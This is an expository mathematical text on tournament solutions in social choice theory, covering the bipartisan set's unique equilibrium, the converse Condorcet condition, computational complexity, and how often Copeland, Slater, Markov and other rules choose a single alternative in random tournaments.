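| c | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| d | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |

No average is negative, so this is an equilibrium strategy, and the bipartisan set is {a, b, d}. An opponent who names c or e loses a third of a point on average. In the changed example, a beats every other alternative, so the only equilibrium strategy is to always name a.

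Laslier and Laslier show that if opponents in the table tennis process are drawn from the equilibrium lottery instead of with equal probability, the long-run shares at the table are the equilibrium probabilities. In the example, drawing opponents equally from a, b and d also gives those three equal shares.

Laslier and Laslier use this link to show how a simple learning process can find the equilibrium. An urn starts with balls for each alternative. At each step, we draw three balls, replacing each before drawing the next. The winner between the first two faces the third, and we add a ball for the final winner. With probability one, the proportions in the urn approach the equilibrium lottery. If we draw only two balls and add one for the winner, alternatives outside the bipartisan set still shrink to a negligible share, but the proportions of those inside it may cycle forever. A Condorcet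 winner is the only member of the bipartisan set, so drawing two balls is enough for its share to approach one.

### One equilibrium, on an odd number of alternatives

Every tournament has exactly one equilibrium strategy, and that strategy gives positive probability to an odd number of alternatives. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, credits the uniqueness result to David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan in 1992. Their proof uses linear algebra, while a proof by Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton uses odd and even numbers. The proof below combines both ideas, following Thananopavarn (2024) in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*.

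Let p be an equilibrium strategy, and let B be the set of alternatives against which p breaks even on average. Any two equilibrium strategies break even against each other, because neither can lose on average. If an equilibrium strategy used an alternative outside B, p would beat that strategy on average. So every equilibrium strategy, including p, uses only alternatives in B.

Take any y in B. Since p breaks even against y, the alternatives that beat y have the same total probability as those that y beats. All the probabilities add up to 1, so

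2 · (total probability of the dominators of y) + p(y) = 1.

There is one such equation for each member of B, and as many unknowns as equations. In the equation for y, the coefficient of p(y) is 1 and every other coefficient is 0 or 2. The determinant adds and subtracts products that each take one coefficient from every row and column. The product along the diagonal is 1, and every other product is even because it contains a 0 or a 2. The determinant is therefore odd, so it cannot be zero, and the equations have only one solution, which consists of fractions.

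Now write these fractions with their lowest common denominator N, so that p(y) = n(y)/N. Multiplying the equation by N gives

2 · (a whole number) + n(y) = N,

so n(y) is odd if N is odd and even if N is even. If N were even, all the numerators would be even too, and we could cancel a factor of 2. So N and all the numerators are odd. No numerator is zero, which means that p uses every member of B. The numerators add up to N, and only an odd number of odd numbers can have an odd sum, so B has an odd number of members.

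Let q be any equilibrium strategy. It must break even against p, and p uses every member of B, so q must break even against each of them. It therefore satisfies the same equations as p. These equations have only one solution, so q = p.

In the example B is {a, b, d}, the determinant is 9, and the probabilities are 1/3 each. The theorem also helps us find B, which must have one, three or five members. B cannot have one member because no alternative beats all the others. If it had five, some lottery over all five would break even against every alternative, but the equations give a, b, c, d and e the values 1/7, 3/7, −1/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and a probability cannot be negative. So B has three members, which must form a cycle and have equal probabilities. Of the four cycles, a, c, d loses on average to b, while b, c, e and b, d, e lose on average to a, which leaves a, b, d.

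The payoffs also give a direct proof that the lottery uses an odd number of alternatives. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) shows that the determinant of the payoff table is an odd square when the number of alternatives is even. A lottery that used an even number of alternatives would have to break even against each of them, which gives one equation per alternative. Because an odd square is not zero, the only solution to these equations gives every alternative probability zero, which is not a lottery.

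The same parity argument works when victories count unequally, as long as every payoff between different alternatives is an odd whole number. With an odd number of voters, every majority margin is odd, so there is only one maximal lottery. Brandl proves more generally that whenever a symmetric zero-sum game has a single equilibrium strategy, that strategy uses an odd number of alternatives. This can fail without symmetry, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of that game uses both sides of the coin.

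### What happens when a loser withdraws or a rival has copies

The Copeland, Slater and Markov solutions pick a alone in the example although d beats a, so a single choice is not always a Condorcet winner. All three rules reject b, but removing it changes their choice. Among the remaining alternatives, a beats c, c beats d, d beats a, and each of them beats e. All three rules then pick a, c and d, so they violate the strong superset property.

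The bipartisan set satisfies this property. If we remove an alternative that the equilibrium lottery does not use, the lottery still doesn't lose on average to any of those that remain, so it is also the equilibrium of the smaller tournament. In the example, we can remove c, e or both, and the choice remains a, b and d.

The bipartisan set also satisfies γ̂. If B and C have the same bipartisan set X, then the equilibrium lottery on each is also the equilibrium on X alone, so the two lotteries are the same. This lottery does not lose on average to any alternative in B or C, so it is the equilibrium on their union. The bipartisan set is therefore stable. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues proved that no stable solution is more discriminating than the bipartisan set, which keeps half of the alternatives on average.

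The same contrast appears when an alternative is copied. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, and we replace x with three copies that beat y, lose to z, and form a cycle among themselves. Now z has three victories, each copy has two, and y has one. The Copeland, Slater and Markov solutions pick z alone, only because z beats x and x was copied. In the Markov process, z has a share of 3/7 and each of the others has 1/7.

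The equilibrium lottery still gives y and z probability one third each, and divides the remaining third equally among the three copies. The bipartisan set therefore contains all five alternatives. Thananopavarn proves that the probabilities always divide in this way, and calls this tournament Rock Paper Scissors Turtle Balloon.

The probabilities do not rank the alternatives, however. Here y has only one victory, the fewest of all, yet it has the same probability as z and three times that of each copy. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note that a rule that picked only the alternatives with the highest probability would not be monotonic, meaning an alternative could drop out of the choice set by improving its results.

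### Inside the uncovered set

All four solutions are refinements of the uncovered set. This gives a second proof that they elect the Condorcet winner alone, because the uncovered set is Condorcet-consistent and so is every refinement of a Condorcet-consistent solution.

To prove the inclusions, suppose x covers y, meaning that x beats y and everything y beats. We need to show that none of the four rules picks y.

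**Copeland.** x has a higher score than y.

**Slater.** Swapping x and y in any ordering with y on top increases its agreement with the tournament, so no such ordering has the highest agreement. The swap corrects the pair x, y. The only other pairs it reorders are x, z and y, z for each alternative z between x and y. If y beats z, then x does too, and the ordering agrees with the tournament on exactly one of these two pairs both before and after the swap. If z beats y, the ordering agrees with the tournament on at most one of them before the swap and at least one after it.

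**Markov.** Because x beats y and everything y beats, the right side of the equation for x is at least p(y) larger than the right side of the equation for y. The left side also counts fewer dominators for x than for y. So p(x) > p(y) unless p(y) is zero, and in either case y does not have the largest share.

**Bipartisan.** Suppose the equilibrium lottery gave a positive probability to some alternative y other than the Condorcet winner x. Moving all of that probability to x would give a second equilibrium strategy, because x does at least as well as y against every alternative. This contradicts the uniqueness of the equilibrium strategy.

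*Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions* (Seedig, 2014) gives an example of how much these inclusions can narrow the choice. In a tournament with six alternatives, the top cycle has five members, the uncovered set has three, and the Copeland set has one.

The bipartisan set also lies inside the minimal covering set. The Copeland, Slater and Markov sets can be disjoint from the minimal covering set, and they can also be disjoint from the Banks set. Brandt and Grundbacher summarize the search for the smallest examples. For the Copeland and Banks sets, Moulin found a tournament with 13 alternatives, and Olivier Hudry proved that no smaller one exists. For the Slater and Banks sets, the smallest known example has fallen from 75 alternatives to 16 and then to 14, and a computer search has ruled out any with fewer than 11.

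In Brandt and Grundbacher's tournament with 36 alternatives, each of the nine members of the bipartisan set beats 19 others, and each of the 27 members of the Banks set beats 17. Copeland's rule therefore selects the bipartisan set and no member of the Banks set.

De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000), in *Choosing from a weighted tournament*, show that Kemeny's rule, which uses the size of each majority, sometimes picks only covered alternatives, although it always stays inside the top cycle. Slater's rule, which ignores the sizes, never picks a covered alternative. The bipartisan set has two versions, because the game's payoffs can be the majority margins or only victories and defeats, and the two versions can also be disjoint.

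### How hard are they to compute?

We can check whether there is a Condorcet winner without knowing all the results. A Condorcet winner would win every match in a knockout, so only the alternative left after m − 1 comparisons can be one. We then compare this alternative with the ones it has not met. This takes fewer than 2m comparisons in total, while a full tournament has m(m − 1)/2. All four rules elect the Condorcet winner alone, so the harder calculations are necessary only when there is no Condorcet winner.

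Once we know all the results, finding the Copeland set requires only addition. In general, though, we must look at a fixed fraction of them. *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2026) proves that even a quantum computer, which can solve some search problems with far fewer queries than an ordinary computer, needs a number of comparisons proportional to m² to find the whole Copeland set. It needs only about m^(3/2) comparisons to find one member.

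Finding the Markov set requires solving m linear equations, which takes about as long as multiplying two m × m matrices. Finding the bipartisan set requires solving a linear program, which means satisfying a list of linear inequalities, and fast methods exist for this.

In *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)*, Brill, Freeman and Conitzer (2021) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an alternative can still end up in the bipartisan set when some comparisons have not yet taken place. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question unless P = NP. Such algorithms do exist for the same question about the Copeland set, the uncovered set and the top cycle.

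Deciding whether an alternative belongs to the Slater set is NP-hard, even when all the pairwise results are known. Three independent proofs of this appeared in 2006 and 2007. Lampis later settled the exact difficulty by proving a conjecture of Hudry's. The problem is among the hardest that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could put many questions at once to a device that answers any question in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is true even of tournaments that come from only seven voters.

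Fast methods can find an ordering whose number of contradicted results is as close to the minimum as we like, but the alternative on top may not be a Slater winner. If there is a Condorcet winner that is not on top, moving it there always reduces the number of contradicted results.

The table covers these four solutions, those of the previous section, and the rules TRIV, which picks every alternative, and CNL, which drops only a Condorcet loser. The last column refers to deciding whether a given alternative is in the choice set. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of alternatives.

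| Solution | Includes the Condorcet winner | Elects it alone | Choice set in the example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIV | yes | no | a, b, c, d, e | fast |
| CNL | yes | no | a, b, c, d, e | fast |
| Top cycle | yes | yes | a, b, c, d, e | fast |
| Uncovered set | yes | yes | a, b, c, d | fast |
| Banks set | yes | yes | a, b, c, d | NP-complete |
| Minimal covering set | yes | yes | a, b, d | fast |
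| Minimal extending set | yes | yes | a, b, d | NP-hard |
| Tournament equilibrium set | yes | yes | a, b, d | PSPACE-complete |
| Copeland set | yes | yes | a | fast |
| Slater set | yes | yes | a | complete for parallel access to NP |
| Markov set | yes | yes | a | fast |
| Bipartisan set | yes | yes | a, b, d | fast |

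## If exactly one alternative is chosen, must it be a Condorcet winner?

Only some rules guarantee that an alternative chosen alone is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats all the others. In the five-alternative example, the Copeland, Slater and Markov solutions all pick only a, although d beats a. The guarantee holds for the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal covering set, the minimal extending set, the tournament equilibrium set and the bipartisan set.

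A tournament solution S satisfies the converse condition if S(T) = {x} only when x is the Condorcet winner of T. Condorcet consistency requires the reverse, that S(T) = {x} whenever x is the Condorcet winner of T. A solution with both properties chooses a single alternative exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, so a group that sees only one alternative chosen knows that no majority prefers another to it. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note that voters can manipulate every Condorcet-consistent solution that violates the converse condition.

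The condition is weak on its own. TRIV satisfies it because it picks every alternative, so it never picks just one out of two or more. CNL also satisfies it. CNL drops only a Condorcet loser, so it narrows the choice to one alternative only when there are two, and then it picks the winner.

### Why no solution always picks one

The three-cycle shows that no tournament solution can always pick a single alternative. The same problem occurs for every larger number of alternatives except four.

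Symmetry can prevent a solution from choosing a single alternative. A symmetry of a tournament is a renaming of its alternatives that preserves every pairwise result. If a symmetry takes x to y, then every solution must pick both or neither, as *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* points out. So a solution can pick x alone only if every symmetry leaves x in place.

If the number of alternatives m is odd and at least three, they can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next (m − 1)/2 clockwise. Rotating the circle by one place moves every alternative but keeps all the results, so every solution must pick all m. Alspach (1970), in *On Point-Symmetric Tournaments*, calls these rotation tournaments and counts the tournaments whose symmetries can take any alternative to any other. Up to relabelling, there is one such tournament on three alternatives, one on five, two on seven (out of 456)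 and three on nine. They are rare, but one is enough to rule out a solution that always picks a single alternative.

If m is even and at least six, split the alternatives into a first group of three and a second group of m − 3, which is also odd and at least three. Arrange each group in a circle, and let every member of the first group beat every member of the second. Rotating both circles at once keeps all the results and moves every alternative, so again no solution can pick just one.

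With four alternatives, this construction would leave one alternative in a group by itself, and rotation could not move it. No other construction works either. These are the four possible shapes:

| Scores | Structure | Alternatives that every symmetry leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | an ordering | all four |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | a Condorcet winner above a cycle | the Condorcet winner |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | a cycle above a Condorcet loser | the Condorcet loser |
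| 2, 2, 1, 1 | one cycle through all four | all four |

In the last shape, a symmetry could only swap the two alternatives with score 2 or the two with score 1. But one of each pair beats the other, and a swap would reverse that result. Alspach uses the general fact that the number of alternatives to which symmetries can take a given x, counting x itself, is always odd. This explains the exception. Four is not a sum of odd numbers that are all at least three, so at least one alternative must stay in place under every symmetry.

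A rule for exactly four alternatives can therefore treat them equally and always pick one. But in the third shape, such a rule can only pick the alternative that loses to all the others, so it must sometimes elect a Condorcet loser.

In *Refinements and Randomised Versions of Some Tournament Solutions*, Kruger and Airiau look for rules that treat alternatives equally and pick small sets without an outside tie-break. The converse condition, that an alternative chosen alone must be a Condorcet winner, is relevant to such rules.

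### Removing the losers

The strong superset property requires that removing unchosen alternatives leaves the choice set unchanged. If A is the set of all alternatives, then

if S(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then S(B) = S(A).

Herman Chernoff stated this as a postulate of rational choice in 1954. According to Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, other authors have since called it "outcast" and the attention filter axiom. It ensures that the result doesn't change when losing alternatives withdraw. Stability is equivalent to this postulate together with γ̂, which says that a set chosen from B and also from C is chosen from their union.

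Suppose S has this property and follows majority rule on pairs, which means that it picks only the winner from any two alternatives. Let S(A) = {x}, and let y be any other alternative in A. Removing unchosen alternatives doesn't change the choice, so we can remove everything except x and y and get S({x, y}) = {x}. By majority rule on pairs, x beats y. This holds for every y, so x is the Condorcet winner.

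The earlier proof that γ̂ and majority rule on pairs imply Condorcet consistency went from pairs up to the whole set, while this argument goes from the whole set down to pairs. A stable solution that follows majority rule on pairs therefore picks a single alternative exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

This proof fails without majority rule on pairs. The reverse of COND, which chooses only the Condorcet loser if there is one, has the strong superset property, because a Condorcet loser remains one when other alternatives are removed. But when it chooses a single alternative, that alternative loses to every other.

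Like the bipartisan set, the top cycle has the strong superset property. After we remove alternatives outside the top cycle, it is still a dominant set, meaning that its members beat every other remaining alternative. If it contained a smaller dominant set D, then D would also beat the removed alternatives, because D is part of the top cycle. D would therefore have been dominant before the removal, which is impossible because the top cycle is the smallest dominant set.

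For the minimal covering set M, the proof takes one more step. M is still a covering set after we remove alternatives outside it, so the smaller tournament has a minimal covering set M′ inside M. We need to show that M′ is also a covering set of the original tournament. M′ covers every alternative outside it that we did not remove, so let y be one we removed. Some z in M covers y in M ∪ {y}.

1. If z is in M′, it also covers y when we add y to M′.
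2. If z is not in M′, some v in M′ covers z when we add z to M′. Within M′, v beats everything that z beats, and z beats everything that y beats. So v beats everything there that y beats. It also beats y, because if y beat v, then z would beat v, whereas v beats z. So v covers y.

M′ is therefore a covering set of the original tournament. M is the smallest one, so M′ = M.

### Half of the property is enough

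The strong superset property combines two requirements. When removing unchosen alternatives reduces A to B, the choice must not gain any alternatives (S(B) ⊆ S(A)) or lose any (S(B) ⊇ S(A)). Either requirement implies the converse condition for a solution that follows majority rule on pairs. Suppose S(A) = {x}, and let y be any other alternative in A. If the choice cannot gain alternatives, S chooses only x from {x, y}. If it cannot lose any, S's choice from {x, y} includes x, and majority rule selects only the winner of a pair. In both cases x beats y.

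The uncovered set and the Banks set violate the full property, since in the example both drop c when e is removed. But Brandt proved that removing unchosen alternatives never adds an alternative to either set. For the uncovered set, this is because every covered alternative is covered by some uncovered one. The uncovered one stays when unchosen alternatives are removed, so the covered alternative remains covered.

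Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig proved the reverse for the minimal extending set, which can add alternatives but never drops any.

Copeland, Slater and Markov fail both requirements. They pick only a from the example, but if we remove the losing alternatives b, c and e, they pick only d, which had also lost.

### Looking at the alternatives that beat the choice

The converse condition also follows from how a rule treats an alternative's dominators, the alternatives that beat it. If x has any dominators, they form a smaller tournament, from which S picks at least one alternative. If S also picks one of these from the whole tournament, then x cannot be the only choice, since x does not dominate itself.

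Any alternative x that loses to something loses to an uncovered alternative. Let y be uncovered among the alternatives that beat x, which means that y reaches each of the others in at most two steps. Since y beats x, it also reaches everything that x beats in two steps, through x. So y reaches every other alternative in at most two steps and is uncovered in the whole tournament.

For the Banks set, Miller and colleagues prove the same by starting a chain with x and an alternative that beats it. The alternative at the top of the finished chain belongs to the Banks set and beats x.

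If the tournament equilibrium set contains only one alternative, that alternative is a Condorcet winner. Let x belong to a minimal retentive set R, which contains all the serious challengers of its members. If something beats x, then x has at least one serious challenger, which is in R and therefore also in the tournament equilibrium set. This argument doesn't assume that R is the only minimal retentive set, so it also covers tournaments that violate Schwartz's conjecture.

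In the five-alternative example, only d dominates a, so every rule must pick d from the dominators of a. Copeland, Slater and Markov all pick a from the whole tournament, so they would have to pick d as well, but they leave it out.

### The minimal extending set

If the minimal extending set chooses exactly one alternative, that alternative is a Condorcet winner. The rule returns a union of extending sets, and no extending set is empty, because the Banks set of a single alternative contains it. So if the union is {x}, then {x} must be an extending set, and no other alternative y is in the Banks set of {x, y}. The Banks set of a pair contains only the winner, so x beats every y.

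The proof also covers the very large tournaments in which the minimal extending set violates the strong superset property. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig reported in 2017 that the rule satisfies the standard properties on every tournament with up to 12 alternatives and on every random tournament they tested by computer.

### Why these rules never pick exactly two

A choice set of exactly two alternatives would be odd, because a majority prefers one of them to the other. The seven solutions that satisfy the converse condition never return such a set.

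A rule S with the strong superset property cannot choose exactly two alternatives. Suppose S(A) = {x, y} and x beats y. Removing the unchosen alternatives must leave the choice unchanged, so S({x, y}) = {x, y}, but majority rule on pairs picks x alone. The proof uses only the requirement that removing unchosen alternatives never drops a chosen one. The requirement that removing them never adds a new one to the choice is not enough. CNL satisfies it, but picks the top two from an ordering of three alternatives.

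The uncovered set, the Banks set and the tournament equilibrium set each choose only the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is none, every chosen alternative is beaten by some alternative and therefore, as we have just shown, by another chosen one. If we start at any chosen alternative and keep moving to a chosen one that beats it, we eventually return to one we have visited, because there are finitely many. This gives a cycle among the chosen alternatives. The cycle has at least three members, because two alternatives cannot beat each other, so if the rule chooses exactly three, they form a cycle.

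The bipartisan set always has an odd number of members, but the other rules can pick four alternatives, as the uncovered set and the Banks set do in the example.

The minimal extending set again needs a direct argument. Suppose it is {x, y}, where x beats y. Then there is no Condorcet winner, because the rule would have picked it alone. By the argument in the previous subsection, neither {x} nor {y} is an extending set, so {x, y} must be an extending set. Since x is not a Condorcet winner, some third alternative z beats x. If z also beats y, it is the Condorcet winner of {x, y, z}. If y beats z, the three form a cycle. In both cases the Banks set of {x, y, z} contains z, so {x, y} is not an extending set, which is a contradiction.

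### How Copeland, Slater and Markov fail

No Condorcet-consistent solution can violate the converse condition with fewer than four alternatives, because every solution picks all three from a three-cycle.

With four alternatives, the Slater and Markov rules can each choose a single alternative that is not a Condorcet winner. In the earlier tournament where w beats x and y, x beats y and z, y beats z, and z beats w, both rules choose only w.

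Copeland picks both w and x in this tournament, although w beats x. This does not violate the converse condition, which applies only when a single alternative is chosen. Copeland never violates the condition with four alternatives. The scores add up to 6, the number of pairs. If a single alternative had the highest score without beating all the others, its score would be at most 2 and the others' at most 1, so the total would be at most 5.

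With five alternatives, the scores add up to 10. An alternative that loses to another scores at most 3. If it is the only Copeland winner, it must score exactly 3, because with a score of 2 or less the other four would score at most 1 each, and the total would be at most 6. The other four then score at most 2 each and add up to 7, so their scores must be 2, 2, 2 and 1. Three of the twelve shapes on five alternatives have these scores, including the shape of the five-alternative example. In one of the three, the Copeland winner loses only to the alternative with the lowest score.

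Failures also occur with every larger number of alternatives. Adding alternatives that lose to all the original ones does not change the choice, because the Copeland scores of the originals all rise by the same amount, the new alternatives go to the bottom of every Slater ordering, and their share in the Markov process is zero.

A sole Copeland winner can lose to almost half of its rivals. If an odd number m of alternatives are arranged in a circle and each beats the next (m − 1)/2, they all have the same number of victories. Reversing one of x's defeats gives x (m + 1)/2 victories, while every other alternative has at most (m − 1)/2, so Copeland picks x alone. But x still loses to (m − 3)/2 others, which is 49 out of 100 when m is 101. No sole Copeland winner can have more defeats when m is odd, because it must have more victories than the average of (m − 1)/2.

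Some rules often choose a single alternative in small tournaments without a Condorcet winner. Kruger and Airiau compared rules on 34 tournaments with six alternatives whose top cycle contains all six. Copeland chose one alternative in 18 of them and two in seven. The Banks set had at least three members in all 34, and exactly three in 14.

Kruger and Airiau's own rules are also decisive in this way. One starts from a contest in which the alternatives enter one at a time and the winner of each comparison stays on. The result depends on the order of entry. Taking every alternative that wins under some order treats the alternatives equally and gives the top cycle. Kruger and Airiau's rule instead picks the alternative that wins under the most orders. In the tournament on w, x, y and z, w wins under ten of the 24 orders, x and z under six each, and y under two. The rule picks w alone, although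 z beats it, while the top cycle contains all four.

Whether this counts against a rule depends on what the group wants from the choice set. If the choice set is the final decision, a rule that satisfies the converse condition is of little help when there is no Condorcet winner, because it then returns at least two alternatives (at least three for all seven rules above). A defender of Copeland can say that a is a reasonable choice in the example, since reversing one result would make it the Condorcet winner. But if the choice set is meant to show which alternatives have a serious claim, leaving out d hides that a majority prefers d to a.

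### From smaller choice sets to larger ones

If a solution S satisfies the converse condition, so does every coarsening S′ of S, meaning a solution that always chooses at least the alternatives S chooses. If S′(T) = {x}, then S(T) is a non-empty subset of {x}, so S(T) = {x}. Since S satisfies the condition, x is the Condorcet winner.

In particular, every Condorcet-consistent coarsening of S picks a single alternative exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. It is therefore enough to prove the converse condition for the bipartisan set, because the minimal covering set, the uncovered set and the top cycle all contain it. If the equilibrium lottery assigns probability 1 to x, then no alternative beats x, since an opponent could otherwise gain by playing that alternative, so x is the Condorcet winner.

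If S picks at least three alternatives whenever there is no Condorcet winner, then so does any coarsening of S. A coarsening that is also Condorcet-consistent therefore never picks exactly two. Without Condorcet-consistency, it could pick two when a Condorcet winner exists, as CNL does when three alternatives are transitively ordered.

Condorcet consistency passes in the opposite direction, from a solution to its refinements. A solution therefore has both properties if it always contains the bipartisan set and always lies inside the top cycle. A refinement of such a solution can still violate the converse condition, as the Copeland set does even though it lies inside the uncovered set. Adding the members of the bipartisan set to the Copeland set fixes this. The combined rule lies inside the uncovered set, so it elects a Condorcet winner alone, and it contains the bipartisan set, so it never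 picks any other alternative alone. In the five-alternative example, it picks a, b and d instead of only a.

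## How often is only one alternative chosen?

How often a solution chooses a single alternative depends on where the tournament comes from. If a coin toss decides each comparison, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of alternatives grows. The seven solutions that satisfy the converse condition, and so choose a single alternative only if it is a Condorcet winner, then almost never choose just one. Condorcet winners are much more common in tournaments built from real preference data, where 345 out of 354 have one.

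### The chance of a Condorcet winner

In the uniform random model, a fair coin decides each comparison independently of the others, so all tournaments on the same m labelled alternatives are equally likely. An alternative is the Condorcet winner if it wins all of its m − 1 comparisons, which has probability 1/2^(m−1). No two alternatives can both be Condorcet winners, so we can add the probabilities for all m of them:

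P(there is a Condorcet winner) = m / 2^(m−1).

| Alternatives | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 = 75% |
| 4 | 4/8 = 50% |
| 5 | 5/16 = 31.25% |
| 10 | 10/512 ≈ 2% |
| 20 | 20/524,288 ≈ 0.004% |

With three alternatives there are eight labelled tournaments, and only the two cycles have no Condorcet winner.

The table also gives the chance that each of the seven solutions that satisfy the converse condition picks exactly one alternative. The Slater and Markov solutions do so more often. Of the 64 labelled tournaments with four alternatives, 32 have a Condorcet winner, and both solutions pick only that alternative. Another 24 have scores 2, 2, 1 and 1, and in these both solutions also pick one alternative, although it loses to another. Both solutions therefore pick a single alternative in 56 of the 64 tournaments, or 87.5%.

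With five alternatives, Copeland's rule chooses a single alternative in 600 of the 1,024 labelled tournaments, or 59%. Of these 600, 320 have a Condorcet winner. The other 280, almost half, have scores 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the chosen alternative loses to one other.

### Large random tournaments

In a large random tournament, most of these solutions exclude nothing. The top cycle excludes an alternative only if some smaller group beats every alternative outside it. A given group of k of the m alternatives does this with probability 1/2^(k(m−k)), and summing over all groups gives at most 4.1% when m is 10. The top cycle of ten random alternatives therefore contains all ten about 96% of the time.

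The uncovered set takes a little longer to fill up. An alternative x is uncovered if it reaches every other alternative in at most two steps. It fails to reach y if y beats x, which has probability ½, and no third alternative z loses to x and beats y. Each z provides such a route with probability ¼, so all m − 2 of them fail to with probability (¾)^(m−2). There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs x, y, so the chance that the uncovered set leaves anything out is at most

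½ · m(m − 1) · (¾)^(m−2).

This bound is useless for 20 alternatives, where it exceeds 1, but for 50 it is about 0.1%.

Fey (2007), in *Choosing from a large tournament*, proved that the Banks set also contains every alternative with a probability that tends to 1. The proof divides much of the set of alternatives that x beats, about half of the total m, into many separate chains of about log₂ m alternatives each. If, for at least one chain, no alternative that beats x also beats the whole chain, then x belongs to the Banks set. About m/2 alternatives beat x, and each beats a given chain with a probability of only a few times 1/m, so any one chain has a fair chance of meeting this condition. Because the number of chains grows almost as fast as m, the probability that none meets it shrinks so quickly that its sum over all m alternatives still tends to zero.

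Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, proved the same for the minimal covering set. Moulin's theorem extends the result to any Condorcet-consistent solution that satisfies γ, because every such solution contains the uncovered set. The bipartisan set, by contrast, contains close to half of the alternatives in almost all large tournaments.

### Epstein's problem

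By contrast, the chance that Copeland's rule chooses only one alternative in a random tournament tends to 1 as the number of alternatives grows. Richard Epstein stated this without proof in 1967, and a 1984 survey by Richard Guy still listed it as unproved. Yaakov Malinovsky and John Moon proved it in *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (2022).

Others have since extended the theorem to more kinds of matches between equally strong players. *More on Round-Robin Tournament Models with a Unique Maximum Score* (Malinovsky, 2024) covers matches with more than two possible results. According to *Distinct Extreme Scores in Random Round-Robin Tournaments* (2026), Amir and Malinovsky have covered matches in which the two players can split one point in any proportion.

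In a large random tournament, Copeland's rule almost always picks one alternative, and that alternative is almost never a Condorcet winner. With a probability that tends to 1, every alternative, including the Copeland winner, loses to at least 49% of its rivals. Fey also points out that the gap between the highest and second-highest scores becomes negligible compared with the number of alternatives, so there is little reason to consider the winner much better than the runner-up.

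### Why a stable solution keeps at least half

Stability explains why the bipartisan set keeps half of the alternatives and the other stable solutions keep more. A stable solution satisfies the strong superset property and γ̂. Under the strong superset property, removing unchosen alternatives leaves the choice unchanged. Under γ̂, a set chosen from both B and C is also chosen from their union.

Let Tᵃ be the tournament T with all of a's results reversed. Brandt and colleagues say that a solution satisfies local reversal symmetry if it picks a from exactly one of T and Tᵃ. The "in" half of this property requires the solution to pick a from at least one of the two tournaments, and the "out" half requires it to pick a from at most one.

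In the five-alternative example, the bipartisan set is a, b and d. If we reverse all of e's results, e beats a, c and d and loses to b, and the bipartisan set becomes a, b and e. Copeland's rule violates the "in" half because it rejects b both in the example and after we reverse b's results, when c and d share the highest score.

Every stable solution S satisfies the "in" half. Suppose that S rejects a in both T and Tᵃ.

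1. Take two copies, X and Y, of the tournament that remains when we remove a from T. Divide each copy into the alternatives that beat a, X₁ and Y₁, and those that lose to it, X₂ and Y₂.
2. Let X₁ beat Y₂, Y₂ beat X₂, X₂ beat Y₁, and Y₁ beat X₁.
3. Add any single member y of Y to X. If y is in Y₂, it loses to X₁ and beats X₂, just as a does in T. If y is in Y₁, it has exactly the opposite results, as a does in Tᵃ. In both cases S rejects y.
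4. S therefore picks only members of X from X together with y. By the strong superset property, removing y doesn't change the choice, so S makes this same choice for every y.
5. By γ̂, S makes this choice from X and Y together, so it picks only members of X.
6. The same argument with X and Y exchanged shows that S picks only members of Y, which is impossible because S must pick something.

The earlier counterexample with 24 alternatives is an instance of this construction.

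The "in" half implies that a stable solution picks at least m/2 of the m alternatives on average. Reversing a's results twice restores the original tournament, so we can divide all the tournaments on m labelled alternatives into pairs T and Tᵃ. A stable solution picks a from at least one tournament in each pair, and therefore from at least half of all tournaments. Adding this up over all m alternatives gives the bound. By the same argument, a solution that satisfies the "out" half picks at most m/2 on average.

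The bipartisan set satisfies both halves. Let p be the equilibrium lottery on T without a. If a does not beat p on average, then p is also the equilibrium on T, so the bipartisan set excludes a. If a beats p on average, then p is not the equilibrium on T, and the equilibrium must use a, because an equilibrium without a would also be the equilibrium on the smaller tournament, which is p. The average is never zero, because an equilibrium lottery uses every alternative against which it breaks even. Reversing a's results therefore switches whether a beats p on average, so the bipartisan set contains a in exactly one of T and Tᵃ.

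Its average size is therefore exactly m/2. Seedig notes that the "in" half fails for the Copeland, Slater and Banks solutions and for the tournament equilibrium set, so none of these is stable.

### The whole distribution for the bipartisan set

Reversals also give the exact probability of each possible size of the chosen set. Given a tournament T on m alternatives and a group R of them, we can reverse every result between a member of R and an alternative outside it. R and its complement give the same tournament, so these reversals produce 2^(m−1) different tournaments, including T.

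No two of these tournaments have the same bipartisan set. Suppose that T and T′ share the bipartisan set B. The break-even equations on B have only one solution up to scaling. Changing the sign of the probabilities for members of R in the equilibrium lottery for T′ gives a solution for T, so its entries must all have the same sign. B therefore lies entirely inside or entirely outside R, and we can assume it lies outside, replacing R by its complement if necessary. The results within B are then the same in both tournaments, and so is the lottery. This lottery beats every alternative outside B on average. But if y is in R, all of y's results against B are reversed between T and T′, so the lottery cannot beat y in both. R must therefore be empty, and T′ is T.

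There are exactly 2^(m−1) subsets of the alternatives with an odd number of members, and the bipartisan set always has an odd number. Each odd subset is therefore the bipartisan set of exactly one of the 2^(m−1) tournaments. In the uniform model every odd subset is equally likely, so

P(the bipartisan set has k members) = (number of subsets of size k) / 2^(m−1) for odd k,

and the probability is zero for even k. David Fisher and Robert Reeves found this formula in 1995. With k = 1, it gives the chance of a Condorcet winner again. With five alternatives, the bipartisan set has one member with probability 5/16, three with probability 10/16 and five with probability 1/16, which gives an average of 2.5. With 100 alternatives, it has between 41 and 59 members about 96% of the time.

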